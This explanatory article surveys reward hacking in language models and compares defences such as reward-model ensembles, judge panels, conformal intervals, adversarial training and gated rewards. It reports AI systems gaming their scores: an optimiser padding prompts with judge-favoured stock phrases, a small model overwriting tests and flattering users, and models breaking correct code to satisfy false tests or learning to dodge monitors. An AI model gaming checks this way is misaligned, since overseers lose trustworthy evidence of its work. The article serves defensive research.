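# Defences against reward hacking, compared by what they do and what they need access to

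## Reward hacking, where it arises, and three kinds of defence

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system raises its score by exploiting an error in the scoring, without a matching improvement at the task its designers wanted to measure. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The older examples come mostly from games and simulated robots. In 2016, an OpenAI algorithm learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners collected more points by looping through three targets than by finishing the race. With large language models, the problem also arises in ordinary engineering, because developers now use automatic scores in place of human judgement to train the models, choose among their answers and rewrite their instructions.

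*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes AI agents that check contract clauses against a company's policies. For each clause, the agent decides whether there is a violation, marks the offending text and writes out its reasons. A second language model, the judge, passes those reasons if they match a human reviewer's in substance. An optimiser, also a language model, repeatedly rewrites the agent's instructions to improve the results. In one run, the optimiser detected that the judge gave heavy weight to certain stock terms, and it instructed the agent to open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects (in the usual sense, the share of its flags that point to real defects) did not change.

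### The score and the task

The intended reward, R, is how well the system did its task, here whether the agent found the defects and gave sound reasons. The score, R̂, is the imperfect measurement that the optimiser maximises, here the judge's pass rate. Nobody observes R directly, so developers estimate it from expert review or from tests written independently of the score, and these estimates also have errors.

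Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the proxy gap as the expected score minus the expected intended reward:

proxy gap = E[R̂] − E[R]

The subtraction is meaningful only if both terms are on the same scale. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) subtract in the opposite order, so their gap is negative where Wahi's is positive.

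A gap between R and R̂ does not by itself show reward hacking. If a judge scores every answer ten points too high, the gap is ten points, but the judge still ranks the answers correctly, and an optimiser that follows it will still pick the best ones. The error matters only if it favours some outputs over others. Wahi therefore suggests that developers also check how much the gap has changed since before optimisation, and that they report R and R̂ separately in any case.

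The contract case shows why the starting point matters. In another incident from the same field report, the judge of written reasons failed a sound explanation because a stock phrase was missing from it. Some of the original failures may therefore have been the judge's mistakes, in which case the gap may have been negative at the start. Whether 80.0% overstated the agent's reasoning or 23.1% understated it, the figures do not settle. If the quality of the work stayed where it was, though, the gap rose by 56.9 percentage points, and a team watching only the score would have taken all of that for progress. (Precision in finding defects is also not quite the same thing as quality of explanation. That the explanations got no better is Wahi's reading of an edit that added vocabulary and nothing else.)

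The intended reward did not fall in this example. Wang and colleagues note that some formal work reserves the term "reward hacking" for cases where optimisation makes the true result worse. Wahi also uses it for cases where the score rises but the task result does not change. This broader usage suits engineering practice better, because a team that ships a change that improves only the score has still been misled.

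Wahi's two papers are single-author preprints from September 2026, and they offer different kinds of evidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* is a field report on several months of running such optimisation loops in contract analysis, compliance review and code-quality assessment. It draws on ten test suites of 9 to 100 cases, most with fewer than 20. Each pass rate comes from a single run, every agent and judge belongs to one proprietary model family, and the systems are not public. Wahi also does not give the number of cases behind the 23.1% and 80.0% figures. The smallest set that could yield both has 65 cases, but the suites with written reasons to grade have between 9 and 19, so the "before" and "after" figures probably come from different sets or from pooled ones. The jump is still far larger than the run-to-run variation Wahi reports, typically one case at most, but its exact size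 deserves little weight.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* is a framework paper. It contains definitions, short proofs and a worked numerical example with five possible outputs, but no new experiments on language models. Its production examples come from the field report, so it does not independently confirm them.

### What produces the score

An evaluator is whatever produces the score. Language model developers use a few common types, and each fails in a different way.

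A reward model is a neural network that gives an output a number. To build one, developers show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train the network to give the preferred response the higher number. In the standard formulation, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

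P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

That one number has to reflect everything people care about in a response, from accuracy to tone. Wang and colleagues point out that features which often accompanied human approval in the training data, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, can then earn a high score on their own.

A judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade outputs, usually against a written rubric. The contract judge was of this type. A judge needs no preference data, but it has the underlying model's blind spots, and its verdict depends on both the rubric's wording and how the judge interprets it.

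A checker is a program that decides success, such as a test suite for code, a comparison with a known answer, or a proof checker. Checkers can be hacked because they cover so little. A test suite examines only some of the requirements in a specification, and an answer matcher gives full marks to a lucky guess. People often assume that checkers are safe from hacking because persuasive wording has no effect on them.

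### What the optimiser changes

Wahi uses "substrate" for what an optimiser changes, and distinguishes model weights, the selection among sampled outputs, and persistent text such as a reused prompt. Changing any of these changes the system's policy, which is the distribution of outputs it produces for each input, however that distribution arises.

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, an evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) to make high-scoring answers more probable. Over many rounds, these adjustments can change a model substantially, and the changes apply to every later input. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing against a reward model. The score kept rising,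 while results on external benchmarks eventually declined. Habits that the reward model favoured spread to most responses, and even to the models' written reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score. Reward hacking also occurs in small models. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* introduces training environments in which Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters, hacks a coding task by overwriting the tests and a medical chat task by sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

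Training of this kind often includes a brake, which requires a measure of how far the policy has moved. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and an original policy π₀, it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y for a given input. The natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats. If a model used to answer "yes" and "no" equally often and now answers "yes" nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. It is zero if nothing has changed, and infinite if the new policy can produce something that the old one never could. Developers commonly subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward, so that training maximises E[R̂] − β·KL(π‖π₀), with β setting the strength of the brake. The idea is to keep the model in the region where score and task still rise together, before they part company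 in what researchers call overoptimisation.

Selection does not change the model's weights. In best-of-n, the system samples n outputs for the same input and returns the one with the highest score. Every output it returns is one the model could already produce, yet the search can be very effective at finding an evaluator's mistakes. Suppose a model produces a worthless answer once in 200 attempts, and the evaluator ranks that answer above all others. Best-of-n then returns it 0.5% of the time with one sample, 39% of the time with 100 samples (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰), and 99% of the time with 1,000 samples. An error too rare for anyone to notice when validating the evaluator can therefore make up most of what users see.

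In prompt optimisation, an optimiser, typically another language model, examines cases where the system failed, proposes a revision to the system's instructions or examples, and keeps the revision if the score improves. People can read the new text, compare it with earlier versions and undo the change, which they cannot easily do with a set of weights. The effect of a revision can still be hard to predict from its text, since a one-line instruction can change a model's outputs a great deal and a long addition can have almost no effect. Because the prompt persists, one bad instruction affects every later case.

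All of these methods can exploit the same flaw in an evaluator. Wahi's optimiser wrote the vocabulary that the contract judge favoured into the prompt. With the same judge, reinforcement learning could make that vocabulary more probable, and best-of-n would tend to return candidates that happened to contain it.

### Hacking without weight updates

Researchers had traditionally studied reward hacking in systems whose parameters change during training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave one of the early demonstrations that it can also happen within a single conversation. The study started with 23 college application essays by human applicants and used one language model as both author and judge. The judge scored each essay out of ten against a rubric and suggested improvements, the author revised it, and the cycle ran five times. Human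 graders, three to an essay, scored the versions using the same rubric, and no grader saw more than one version from the same sequence of revisions.

When GPT-3.5 filled both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both the judge's and the humans' scores kept improving.

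Another copy of the judge, which saw each essay on its own and none of the earlier dialogue, gave scores close to the human ones. The divergence therefore cannot come entirely from a general bias in the model's taste, and the dialogue history must have contributed. When author and judge saw different numbers of past rounds, the difference between judge and human scores was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of one model, given the same context, come to misread the rubric in the same way. The effect was milder with GPT-4, where the judge's scores were inflated but human ratings rose in the later rounds. The experiment covered a single subjective task and used models that are now old, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

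In parallel work from the same year, Alexander Pan and colleagues had a model revise tweets to attract more engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. Jane Pan and colleagues regard this as a harmful side effect, distinct from their own finding that a score diverged from the quality it was meant to measure. Both results are called in-context reward hacking.

Reward hacking persists in later models. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 184 programming problems. It swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests in each problem, so that a correct program would fail both. In each round the model saw one failing test and could revise its program. All six models became less accurate over the rounds. GPT-5 tended to break a correct program to satisfy a wrong test, then restore it once a correct test came up. Claude Sonnet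 4.5's accuracy kept falling, although it had improved from round to round on the unaltered problems.

This behaviour counts as reward hacking because the program comes to satisfy more of the visible feedback while doing its real job worse. The definition concerns the score and the task, not the model's motives. Here the model received a false report and acted on it. For most models, the most common failure was what Chen and colleagues call semantic drifting, in which the model concludes that it had misunderstood the problem and solves a different one. That looks more like misplaced trust than cheating. Crude tricks, such as writing the expected output directly into the program, were relatively rare. A defence that checks only for signs of bad intent would therefore miss most of these cases.

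### Three functions of a defence

Defences against reward hacking fall into groups according to what they act on.

Some defences change the evaluator, R̂, so that its errors are smaller or harder to exploit, for example by combining several reward models or repairing a faulty test. Others leave the score as it is and restrict the permitted behaviour, by limiting what the system may do, which outputs or revisions may pass, or how far the policy may move from where it began. Examples are a KL penalty and a sandbox (an isolated workspace) in which an agent cannot open the file of answers. A third group preserves some evidence about R that the optimiser can neither access nor influence, so that people can find out when the score has diverged from the task. The standard example is a holdout, a set of test cases kept away from the optimiser.

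In the contract case, the team could have rebuilt the judge so that a sound explanation passes in any wording, rejected prompt revisions that prescribe a fixed preamble, or asked human reviewers to check the agent's findings on clauses that the optimiser had never seen. The human check would have shown that the gain wasn't real, but wouldn't have prevented it. Banning fixed preambles would have prevented this trick, but the team would still have needed another way to tell whether the next revision was any better.

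Wahi's framework paper treats keeping unverified changes out of deployment as a further, separate function. Such a gate restricts behaviour, but its value depends on the evidence used to decide what passes. In turn, evidence such as a drop in quality on withheld cases protects nobody until someone has decided how to respond to it.

A mechanism's function depends on how people use it, so the same tests can move from one group to another. Tests are evidence while a developer withholds them and looks at the results only to learn how good the system is. Once passing them earns reward, they are part of the evaluator, even if the model never sees them. In the training method of Chen and colleagues, for example, the model sees one failing public test per round, and its reward is the share of hidden tests that its program passes. Hiding the tests stops the model from copying the expected answers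 into its program, but training can still push the weights towards whatever those tests accept, including mistakes. For evidence, the researchers therefore used 175 problems from a separate benchmark, LiveCodeBench, that had played no part in training.

The same applies to a monitor, which detects hacking rather than measuring task success. It provides evidence when researchers investigate its alarms. But if training subtracts points for every alarm, the monitor becomes part of the evaluator, and the model may learn to avoid setting off the alarm instead of learning not to hack.

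*A quick list of reward hacking interventions*, a forum post with additions from mid-2025, uses different categories. It divides the ways of making a training environment more robust into improving the reward, limiting affordances (the actions open to the model) and changing the distribution of tasks. Its examples are better reward models, a ban on editing test cases, and the removal of bad environments. Improving the reward is work on the evaluator, and limiting affordances is a restriction on behaviour. Removing a badly scored task is closest to repairing the evaluator, because it withdraws cases where the scoring rules fail, although it leaves the rules unchanged. The post has no category for independent evidence in this division, but elsewhere it recommends making high-quality evaluation of reward hacking cheaper.

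The post also lists measures that fit none of the three functions well. One is to ask the model to hack during training, so that hacking does not teach it to disobey instructions, and to stop asking once training ends. Such measures allow hacking during training but are meant to control what the model learns from it. They make sense only when someone is updating the model's weights.

Wang and colleagues sort defences by the cause of hacking. They attribute hacking to the reduction of a complex objective to a simple score, strong optimisation against that score, and the way the evaluator and policy adapt to each other over time. This scheme is good for explaining why hacking happens, but less convenient for a team choosing a defence, because it does not separate improving the score from checking it, which require different access.

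### What a defender needs access to

An access requirement is something a defender must be able to read or change to use a defence. The table gives examples of who typically has this access, though arrangements vary.

| Access to | What it makes possible | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retraining the model, or penalising drift during training | A laboratory training its own model |
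| Activations, the internal values that a model computes as it generates text | Detecting hacking from the model's internal state | A laboratory, or a team running an open-weight model on its own machines |
| Samples | Comparing, filtering or re-ranking outputs | A team using a hosted model |
| The evaluator | Rewriting a rubric, retraining a reward model, repairing tests | A team that wrote its own judge prompt or test suite |
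| The environment | Removing files, tools or permissions | A team running an agent in its own sandbox |
| Protected data | Measuring quality on cases that the optimiser has not seen | An outside evaluator with its own private test cases |

A laboratory that trains a model usually has most of these. It may lack protected data in the strict sense, because the people who hold the test cases are often colleagues of the people who want the score to rise. An outside evaluator may have only samples, but it can hold test cases that the developer has never seen.

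A team using a hosted model, one that runs on the provider's servers, cannot retrain the weights unless the provider offers a way to do so, and it normally cannot see activations. This rules out some promising methods. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), for example, describes small classifiers that use a model's activations to flag hacking token by token, often before it is visible in the finished output. The method is at an early stage, with experiments on one hacking benchmark and a few model families, but even a mature version would require the provider's help. Exact KL divergence can also be impossible to compute, because it requires the probabilities that the model assigns to its outputs, which a hosted service may not reveal. The team can still count edits to a prompt or cap the number of samples, although Wahi points out that an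 edit count measures changes in the text rather than in behaviour.

The team still controls its own judge prompts and tests, the workspace where its agents run, and any cases it sets aside. Wahi's field report comes from much the same position, and its safeguards use prompts, sandboxes, mechanical checks and withheld cases without changing the model's weights.

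## Making a learned evaluator harder to exploit

Developers usually validate a reward model or a judge by checking how often it agrees with people on a fixed set of examples. The flaw in the earlier best-of-n example, where one output in 200 was worthless but overrated, would lower agreement by at most half a percentage point. High average agreement is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the evaluator will be when a search selects for high scores.

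Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models with nearly identical accuracy can behave very differently under optimisation. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, changing only the random seeds. For the largest models on a summarisation task, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. The preference data did little to determine how the models scored unusual outputs, which optimisation tends to produce. A reward model therefore needs to be accurate on the outputs it scores highest among all those the optimiser can reach.

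### Combining several reward models

If separately trained reward models make different mistakes, an output that fools one of them should not fool the rest. An ensemble relies on this. Developers train k reward models on the same preferences from different random seeds, score each output with all of them, and combine the scores r₁, …, rₖ into one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining them:

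- mean: (1/k) Σ rᵢ
- worst case: min rᵢ
- uncertainty-penalised: mean − λ · variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an output.

The ensemble members' scores need a common zero point before the minimum is taken. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its predictions. A member whose scores were all five points lower than the others' would always determine the minimum, and the other members would have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

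Suppose four reward models score two outputs, X and Y:

| Output | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Y | 0.78, 0.78, 0.78, 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The mean ranks X first, and the other two rules rank Y first. X has a variance of 0.0675, so the uncertainty penalty puts Y first only if λ is above about 0.30. With λ = 0.1, X would still win by 0.793 to 0.78. The median, which people often recommend as a robust average, would also rank X first, because it ignores a single outlying score.

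Y is the better choice only if the dissenting model is right. If that model has misjudged a good answer, the cautious rules reject that answer.

Now suppose that all four models overrate long answers. A padded answer, Z, deserves 0.60, but each model adds 0.25 for its length, so Z scores 0.85 four times. It beats Y under every rule. To see why, write each model's score as

rᵢ = R + b + eᵢ

where R is the intended reward, b is an error that all the models share, and eᵢ is the error of model i alone. The mean is R + b plus the average of the individual errors, and the minimum is R + b plus the lowest of them. The variance does not contain b at all, because adding the same amount to every score leaves their spread unchanged. A rule that sees only the members' scores cannot separate b from real quality.

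### What ensembles achieved in experiments

To track the true reward throughout optimisation, Coste and colleagues used a setup that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people. The 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on those labels. In one version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against the ensemble and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

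The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 samples per prompt. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, so even this search moves the policy by at most about 8.4 nats. Compared with optimising a single reward model, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, taking the mean of the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules did not.

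Overoptimisation was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm. The cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which lowered the final gold score. With noisy labels, the variance among ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% under the uncertainty penalty. Training on the mean had moved the policy towards outputs on which the members disagreed, which the uncertainty penalty is meant to prevent.

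This experiment favoured ensembles because the gold model that supplied the labels also did the final grading, and the only errors the researchers added to the labels were random. A consistent bias among human raters could teach every ensemble member the same preference for length, which random errors do not.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained on real human preferences and got less encouraging results. They compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a fine-tuning ensemble, all members start from the same pretrained network and differ only in the random seed used in fine-tuning. In a pretraining ensemble, each member starts from a separately pretrained network. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with a pretraining ensemble beat the unoptimised model 90% of the time, against 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for the average single model. The rule for combining the members'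 scores made little difference, though taking the minimum generally did worse than the other rules.

The larger reward model used for these comparisons was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. When the researchers instead used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data, they found more reward hacking in the reinforcement learning runs.

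Eisenstein and colleagues also found hacks that every member of the ensemble rewarded. About 8% of the answers in the assistant preference data were formatted as lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original post. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well close to the line between good and bad answers, where they have training data. Far from that data, all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement then makes a wrong score look reliable.

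Pretraining several networks takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single network with three output heads, each producing a score, which reduced overoptimisation compared with an ordinary reward model. According to the literature review in *UMM-RM* (2025), later work found that ensembles of small trainable add-ons (LoRA) resisted hacking better than ensembles of simple output heads. Other researchers average the parameters of several reward models into one. These methods save compute by sharing most of a network among the members, which also makes the members more likely to make the same errors.

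### Panels of judges

A team that cannot train reward models can still have several models judge each answer. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) describes a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each model graded answers independently, and the researchers pooled the verdicts. They measured agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. On three question-answering datasets, the panel scored 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, compared with 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 for GPT-4. It cost between a seventh and an eighth as much.

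Part of that gap came from the wording of the prompt, since an instruction not to overthink raised GPT-4's lowest figure from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel was only slightly better than its best member, and on one dataset Haiku alone did better. The panel had a clearer advantage in reducing self-preference. On a second set of questions, each judge's scores were highest relative to human graders' scores when it graded its own answers, and pooling the judges' scores diluted this bias. Verga and colleagues tested the panel only on answers that nobody had optimised against it.

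Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, the standard formula for the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.45 between judges, 32 judges are worth about 2.1 independent votes, and adding more can never raise that above 1/0.45, or about 2.2. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found results in this range in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* They gave 32 models three language-inference tasks with many human labels per item. Measured by its right-or-wrong errors, the panel was worth only 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes. Measured by how closely it reproduced the spread of human opinion, it was worth 2.3 to 3.75 random human labels per item. They extrapolate that an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth at most about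 4 such labels.

They also improved panels of the five or seven most accurate judges by replacing at most two members of each. The replacements raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and made its majority vote slightly more accurate. The removed judges were among the six most accurate individually, but they duplicated one another's errors.

Some panels apply the worst-case rule by accepting an output only if every judge approves it. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies this approach for database queries, using the results of running the queries as the reference. If three judges each wrongly approve 10% of bad queries and their errors are independent, all three will approve only 0.1% of them. If they make the same errors, the figure remains 10%. Optimising against the panel makes this worse because it selects bad outputs that fool every judge, so correlations measured on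 ordinary outputs may understate the problem.

### Putting an interval around a score

Instead of asking more judges, a team can estimate how far one judge's score may be from a human rating. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumptions about the form of the judge's errors. In its simplest version, a team collects n outputs with human ratings and records the absolute difference between the judge's score and the human one for each. To cover the human rating with probability at least 1 − α, it sorts these differences and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, called q. The interval for a new output with score s is then

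[s − q, s + q]

With 99 rated outputs and a target of 90%, q is the 90th smallest difference. If q is 0.8, a score of 3.6 becomes an interval from 2.8 to 4.4.

Sheng and colleagues tested nine more elaborate versions, most of which use the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible rating. With GPT-4o mini grading summaries from 1 to 5, the narrowest intervals that covered at least 90% of human ratings were 0.69 points wide for factual consistency but 2.87 points wide for coherence. An interval that wide on a scale that spans four points hardly helps to choose between two summaries. On reasoning tasks with only about 200 examples each, some methods also missed the 90% target badly, and one covered just 69% of the ratings on one task.

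As a defence, a team could rank outputs by the lower end of the interval. The simplest version subtracts the same q from every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Only methods that give wider intervals to doubtful outputs can change it. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends conformal intervals to several judges, but adding judges does not remove the main difficulty, which is optimisation itself.

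The coverage guarantee holds only if the new outputs are exchangeable with the calibration outputs, meaning that shuffling the two groups would not change their joint distribution. Outputs found by search break this condition. Suppose one output in 200 is worthless but the judge ranks these outputs above all others, and the interval is wrong only for them. Coverage on randomly sampled outputs is then 99.5%, well above a 90% target. Best-of-n with 1,000 samples returns a worthless output 99.3% of the time, so coverage on the outputs that users see is 0.7%.

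For best-of-n, the team can get a valid interval by running the whole selection process on a set of prompts, having people rate the winning outputs, and calibrating on those ratings. The interval is then valid for later winners as long as the model, the judge, the number of samples and the kind of prompts stay the same. In reinforcement learning or prompt optimisation, the policy keeps changing, so each round of human ratings applies to a policy that has since changed.

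### Training on successful attacks

Adversarial training tries to find the evaluator's mistakes before the main optimisation does. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model to write poor responses that a target reward model would score highly and that were unlike its training data. The attacks worked even on large reward models such as Nemotron 340B. The team then added the successful attacks to the reward model's training data and used the improved model to train a policy. They report more stable training and better final performance than with conventional reward models.

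The difficult step is identifying which high-scoring responses are bad. The reward model cannot do this, since it gave them high scores. The judgement has to come from people, a stronger model or some signal such as disagreement among models. Training will not correct any error that this source shares with the reward model.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) adds evidence from policy training. Two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, were trained with either an ordinary reward model or one trained on adversarial examples. With the adversarially trained reward models, the policies tended to drift less from their starting point, and a language model judge preferred their responses. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly increase that preference. The results are encouraging, but less drift does not necessarily mean better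 responses, and the judge is another learned evaluator that may share the reward model's biases.

### Combining different rewards

Developers also combine rewards for different things, such as correctness and brevity, or the separate items of a rubric, whereas the members of an ensemble all estimate the same thing. Each part can be easier to grade than overall quality, but adding the scores together can create a new way to hack the total, even if each score is accurate.

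Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained models on mathematics problems with one point for a correct answer and one for a response under 200 tokens (word fragments). Short correct solutions existed, so the two aims were compatible. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, with the share of held-out problems that the model solved within four attempts:

| Training reward | Problems solved | Mean length in tokens |
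|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Sum of the two | 22.0% | 9 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Lower of the two | 21.9% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

Under the first three combined rewards, the model stopped working through the problems and wrote only a guess. Training strengthened brevity first because it is easier to be consistently brief than consistently correct.

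Giving brevity a small weight failed because the training algorithm, GRPO, rescales rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and only one is short, the short answer earns w, the weight on brevity, and the others earn zero. After rescaling, the short answer's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, whatever the value of w. On problems too hard for the model to solve, a weight of 0.1 therefore pushes as strongly towards short answers as a weight of 0.5.

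The lower-of-two rule resembles the worst-case rule for ensembles, but a low score means something different here. In an ensemble, a low score from one member suggests that the others may be wrong, whereas a low brevity score doesn't suggest that the answer is incorrect. The rule still gives a long correct solution no reward.

The last row of the table uses a gate. With C for correctness and B for brevity, each 0 or 1, the reward is

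C · (1 + λB) / (1 + λ)

At λ = 1, a wrong answer earns a reward of 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. The model was about five percentage points less accurate than one trained on correctness alone, and its responses were 44% shorter.

Li, Woo and colleagues chose which reward should control the gate by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that moved the policy least. In every setting, this was the correctness reward. They caution that a reward that moves the policy little may still not match the true goal.

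Rubric rewards have the same problem when every item earns points independently. One test rewarded correctness, brevity and, as a deliberate flaw, negative answers. Even with Rubric Dropout, which leaves out random rubric items during training, the model exploited both of the easy rewards, and correctness fell sharply. Because the method chooses items at random, it can drop the most important one as well as the others.

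These experiments used artificial easy rewards and checked correctness against known answers or with unit tests. A gate protects the main reward from the others but doesn't correct errors in the main reward. For essays or legal advice, the main reward would be a judge's opinion, so the developer would still have to make that judge reliable.

### Changing the judge's instructions

The cheapest way to improve a judge is to rewrite its prompt. Wahi tried this over six rounds with a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. The judge tended to be too generous. It gave 4 for robustness to a service that kept allocating memory in a loop and never released it, where a human expert gave 1. After each round, Wahi compared its scores with reference scores for 54 code directories:

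| Round | Change | Exact matches | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added verification steps | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for unclosed event subscriptions | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

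Four rounds of rubric edits changed the result by no more than two directories. The sixth round kept the rubric the same and only moved the rationale ahead of the score. The result improved by five directories over the previous round and three over the original prompt. A language model writes one token at a time, so a judge that gives its score first then writes a rationale to fit it, while a judge that writes the rationale first can base the score on it. Wahi concludes, as a rule of thumb, that constraining the output works better than giving advice about what to value, but the evidence is a single run.

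Senior engineers supplied the reference scores for only 15 of the 54 directories. A language model scored the other 39, after being tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. Most of the measured improvement could therefore be closer agreement with another model.

On a subset used for tuning, the judge matched the human scores 80% of the time, against 51.9% on the full set with the same prompt. Wahi treats the difference as overfitting to the subset, whose size the paper gives as 15 directories in one place and 10 in another. If the subset consisted of the 15 human-scored directories, the judge matched 12 of those and 16 of the other 39 (41%). Part of the drop could then come from the change of labeller. A fairer test would have kept some human-scored directories out of the tuning.

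All six rounds measured agreement on fixed code, so none tested whether the judge had become harder to hack. A judge that writes its rationale first may still reward a stock phrase.

### What each method requires

| Method | What the defender needs |
|---|---|
| Reward-model ensemble | Preference data and the means to train several reward models; for the most diverse ensembles, several separately pretrained networks |
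| Judge panel | Output samples and access to several models, which can all be hosted |
| Conformal interval | Human ratings of representative outputs; for the versions of Sheng and colleagues, also the judge's probabilities for each rating |
| Adversarial training | The reward model's weights and training data, a trainable attacking model, and a trusted way to label its outputs |
| Gated reward | Separate scores for each aim, one of them trustworthy, and control over how they combine; short training runs if the main reward has to be found automatically |
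| Judge calibration | Control of the judge's prompt and output format, and human-scored examples, some of them kept out of tuning |

None of the first three methods needs access to the weights of the system being optimised if the team uses the scores only to choose among that system's outputs. A team with a hosted model can therefore use a panel or calibrate its own judge straight away. It can also train an ensemble on an open-weight model and use it to rank the hosted model's outputs.

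### Hacks that the evaluator has not seen

A learned evaluator generalises from examples, and an optimiser can earn a high score with outputs unlike any of them. The optimiser needs only computing time to query the evaluator again, whereas the defender needs people, or another trusted source, to find out which high-scoring outputs are really bad. On this view, a defender who repairs the evaluator one hack at a time will fall behind the optimiser.

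Defenders of learned evaluators argue that recognising a bad answer is often easier than producing a good one, so a capable judge may reject a trick it has never seen. This sometimes works, but Wahi describes a judge that credited code with defensive programming when the code silently discarded every error. The judge had identified the relevant lines but evaluated them wrongly, so an instruction to look more carefully would not have helped. Adversarial training automates the search for new hacks, which lets the defence scale with computing power, but a person or another system must still label what the search finds.

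A more modest reply seems to me the most convincing: an evaluator does not have to withstand unlimited search.

Suppose better training cuts the frequency of a fatal error from one output in 200 to one in 20,000. Best-of-n with 100 samples then returns a bad output 0.5% of the time instead of 39%, but with 10,000 samples the rate is back at 39%. Making the error a hundred times rarer therefore allows only a hundred times more samples before the problem returns. The results of Coste and colleagues are consistent with this, since their ensembles resisted exploitation in reinforcement learning only when a KL penalty also limited how far the policy could move.

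Retraining the evaluator on fresh human ratings as the policy changes might extend that margin further. Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed and left open whether ensembles would bring similar gains with retraining. Whether or not the evaluator is retrained, its scores keep rising after the work has stopped improving, so a team needs separate evidence to detect that point, such as scores from a second evaluator kept out of the optimisation.

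## Repairing tests and other automatic checkers

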